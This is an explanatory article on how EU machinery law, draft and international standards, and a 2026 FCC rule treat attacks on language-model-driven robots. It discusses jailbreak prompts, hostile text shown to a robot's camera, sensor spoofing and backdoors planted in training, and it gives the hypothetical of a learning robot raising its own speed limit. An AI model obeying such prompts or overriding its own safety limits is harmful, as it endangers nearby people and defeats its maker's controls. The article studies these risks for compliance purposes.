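Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand outside influences, intended or unintended, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. These include "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could put people in danger.

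The rule for ordinary faults is stricter than the rule for attacks. A hardware fault or an error in the control logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the fault. Suppose a planner requests 5 m/s near a person. If the request was a hallucination and the planner counts as part of the control system, the manufacturer should have dealt with the hazard. If an attacker caused the request, the manufacturer can argue that the attack was not reasonably foreseeable. The manufacturer doesn't need that argument if a motion-safety layer blocks the request regardless of its source.

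Several requirements concern the fallback. A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard, so most mobile robots will need a watchdog. A machine must not drop what it is holding when the power fails, so an arm cannot rely on motor torque alone to hold a dangerous load. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, which is difficult for a humanoid that falls when it loses power.

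### Machines that change their own behaviour

If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate with varying levels of autonomy, the regulation also requires its control system to prevent "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". A motion-safety layer can enforce the movement space. Enforcing the task requires something closer to AuthGuard-R's authorisation gate, and what that gate can block depends on how narrowly the manufacturer defines the task. If the task is to deliver packages anywhere in a hospital, a robot that takes medicine to the wrong station is still acting within its task.

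The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A robot that retrains its model from experience clearly fits the phrase. A robot whose language model keeps the same weights after sale fits less well, although its stored memories may still change its behaviour. A cautious manufacturer would assume the rules apply.

The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the operators nor the machine may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. A delivery robot that learns it could finish sooner at 1.5 m/s must not raise its own limit if the higher speed would be dangerous.

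### What the machine must record

The control system must keep a log of interventions and of every version of the safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. In self-evolving machines, software-based safety systems must also record data about their safety decisions and keep it for one year.

Suppose a robot receives a safety update in March 2027 and injures someone in April. If an authority asks for the records in June 2028, the log of the update must still exist, but the data on the layer's decisions may have been deleted. The one-year rule also covers only safety systems, so it doesn't require a record of why a planner with no safety function chose the movement.

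Section 1.1.9 does not specify where the robot should store its evidence. If the log is on the main computer, an intruder with root access can delete it, so a manufacturer should have the robot send a copy to a separate device.

### Is a known adversarial prompt "reasonably foreseeable"?

The EU Machinery Regulation defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is not intended in the instructions but may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". It does not define a reasonably foreseeable malicious attempt or a third party. Courts have not yet clarified the wording, because the rule does not apply until January 2027.

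A publicly known class of adversarial prompt very probably meets the test. Researchers have published such attacks on robots since 2024 and reported high success rates, and anyone can try them by typing or talking. The Regulation refers to malicious attempts, and an attempt to persuade a robot to break its rules is easy to predict, even if the manufacturer could not have predicted the exact wording.

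Which rule applies is less certain. A stranger who holds up a sign with hostile text is a third party, but a user who types a jailbreak is operating the machine, so the Regulation counts that user as its operator. The rule on foreseeable misuse would then fit better. The result is much the same, because the manufacturer must take such misuse into account in the design and can rely on a warning in the manual only as a last resort.

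Both rules require the manufacturer to prevent the hazardous situation, but they don't require the planner to refuse the prompt. If a jailbroken robot drives at someone, a layer that brakes in time may be enough. If the robot picks up a knife, ordinary speed and force limits are not enough, but the manufacturer must still prevent the danger because the Regulation defines a hazard as any potential source of injury or damage to health. Secretly filming someone is not normally a hazard under that definition, so other laws have to cover it.

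| Attack | What the text settles | What it leaves to the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A user types a jailbreak | Predictable misuse counts, even if the manual forbids it | Which harmful actions the robot could carry out |
| A stranger shows the robot hostile text | Foreseeable attempts by third parties count | Who can place text in the camera's view |
| Someone aims a laser at the LiDAR | External influences count, intended or not | Whether an attacker with this equipment is likely at the site |
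| The owner raises the speed limit | Operators must not be able to make hazardous changes | How much effort the protection must withstand |
| An intruder uses a published flaw in the robot's Bluetooth | A remote connection must not create a hazard | Which protection is adequate |

Sensor spoofing is a harder case than a known prompt. The roadside attack on a moving car needed special equipment and a clear view of the LiDAR. A manufacturer could reasonably consider such an attack unlikely for a robot inside a locked warehouse, but less reasonably for one on a public pavement. Mirrors and glass doors produce false readings without an attacker, and the manufacturer has to deal with these as unintended influences. Some measures against them, such as a second type of sensor, also make spoofing harder.

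Tampering by the owner is predictable, as the survey by Quarta and colleagues suggests. The owner may not be a "third party", but other rules require that protective devices not be easy to bypass and that the robot collect evidence of changes to its software. These rules don't require a machine to withstand an owner with tools and unlimited time.

A backdoor planted during training fits the regulation's wording least well, because it is already in the machine when the customer receives it. It might count as an error in the control logic or as intentional corruption of critical software. Either way, a manufacturer that buys a trained model should include the possibility of a backdoor in its risk assessment.

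Attacks also improve after a robot goes on sale, and section 1.2.1 does not specify the date at which an attack must have been foreseeable. If a machine already on sale meets the essential requirements but still presents a risk, authorities must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it.

### The amendments of 2026

In July 2026, the European Union changed the law so that most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's article on cybersecurity names poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, so the new requirements should deal with such attacks more explicitly. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, points out that the requirements' effect will depend on what the Commission's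 future acts contain.

The AI-specific rules may not apply to every robot that runs on a language model. An AI system in a machine counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and an outside body must assess the product. The Regulation requires stricter assessment for self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A robot with a language-model planner and a conventional motion-safety layer might therefore avoid the AI-specific rules, although sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 would still apply. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety layer, which also makes the layer easier to verify.

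IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software, keeps a running list of changes to the regulation, *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. None of the listed changes postpones the start beyond 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)* describes the aims of a further amendment as simpler reporting and digital documents. Parliament passed that amendment on 24 November 2026, but member states' governments still have to adopt it, and it will apply only 30 months after it enters into force, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese*.

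### The European standard on corruption

Manufacturers usually rely on technical standards to turn general legal duties into design decisions. The standard for protection against corruption will be EN 50742, from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. A draft, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), was open for comments until 27 February 2026. By early October, a final draft had gone to a formal vote, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. Manufacturers may therefore have to start applying the Regulation before the standard is finished.

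The draft replaces the yes-or-no question of foreseeability with a scale. The manufacturer first lists the parts whose corruption would affect safety, then assesses how exposed the machine is, how capable the likely attackers are and how much time they would have. It uses this assessment to assign each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL), from SRSL0 for completely isolated networks to SRSL3 for the most serious attack potential.

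Suppose a company sells the same robot to two customers. One uses it in a locked hall on an isolated network, and the other in a hospital corridor with Wi-Fi and a cloud connection. The speed limit has the same function in both places, but it needs a higher security level in the hospital. If the first customer later connects the robot to the internet, the original assessment no longer fits. The manufacturer should document its assumptions about where and how customers will use the robot.

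The Regulation defines risk partly by the probability of an injury, which is hard to estimate for a deliberate attack. The effort an attack requires is easier to estimate, and it drops when someone publishes a working method.

The documentation must also explain how to access and read the robot's logs. If a log is binary, the manufacturer must describe the format well enough for someone else to write a converter. Where digital recording is not reasonably possible, physical evidence such as a broken seal can replace it.

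Manufacturers who already follow IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, may use that route instead. Neither route covers all of section 1.2.1. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) gives the draft's scope as section 1.1.9 and the parts of 1.2.1 on external influences and the five-year log, which leaves out the rules on self-evolving behaviour. According to IBF Solutions, the draft's worked examples include a packaging machine and a radio-controlled crane, so a manufacturer of language-model robots will have to decide for itself how to rate an adversarial prompt.

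### ISO 10218 and industrial robots

The 2025 editions of ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2 added cybersecurity to the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for the company that makes the robot, and Part 2 is for the integrator that installs it in a working cell. Both cover cybersecurity only where it affects safety, so they apply to an attack that changes a speed limit but not to one that steals a production file.

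The two parts call for an assessment of whether security threats could create safety risks, and for protective measures if they could, but leave the detailed methods to security standards. In practice, the robot's maker should document its assessment and state in the instructions which protections it expects the integrator to provide, such as a separate network. The integrator needs a similar record for the whole cell, because a camera or remote-access device added during installation can give attackers a new route to the robot.

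ISO 10218 does not cover service robots or consumer products, so it does not apply to the hospital delivery robot or the household knife robot from earlier sections, even though strangers can approach these robots more easily than a robot in a factory cage.

### The FCC's restriction on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the US, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*, 2026). According to the law firm Fenwick, new devices on the list cannot receive the FCC authorisation that companies need to import or sell them.

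An FCC fact sheet (2026) describes the devices as mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds. Robotic arms bolted to a factory floor should fall outside the definition, according to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The FCC acted on a determination by US security agencies, which warned that hostile actors could use such robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". Section 1.1.9 addresses part of the same danger, but the FCC's notice does not specify which attacks a safety function must withstand. The FCC's list depends on where a robot is made, so it would omit a US-made robot with the same Bluetooth key in every unit but include a foreign-made robot with independent, hard-wired brakes, unless the Department of War granted the foreign-made robot a conditional approval.

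The FCC's approach addresses a threat that the EU wording handles poorly, a hostile manufacturer. A manufacturer that hides a remote-control function in its own robots, or sends them a malicious update, is not obviously a "third party". The manufacturer also writes the risk assessment and, for many machines, declares their compliance itself. The FCC's exclusion of suppliers removes this danger from new purchases, but it also shuts out foreign manufacturers with no hostile intentions.

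Devices authorised before 28 July 2026 may be exempt from the restrictions, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An FCC notice quoted in Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* allows authorised robots to receive software and firmware updates until at least 1 January 2029. If the FCC does not extend that permission, owners of older robots may be unable to get fixes for newly discovered flaws.
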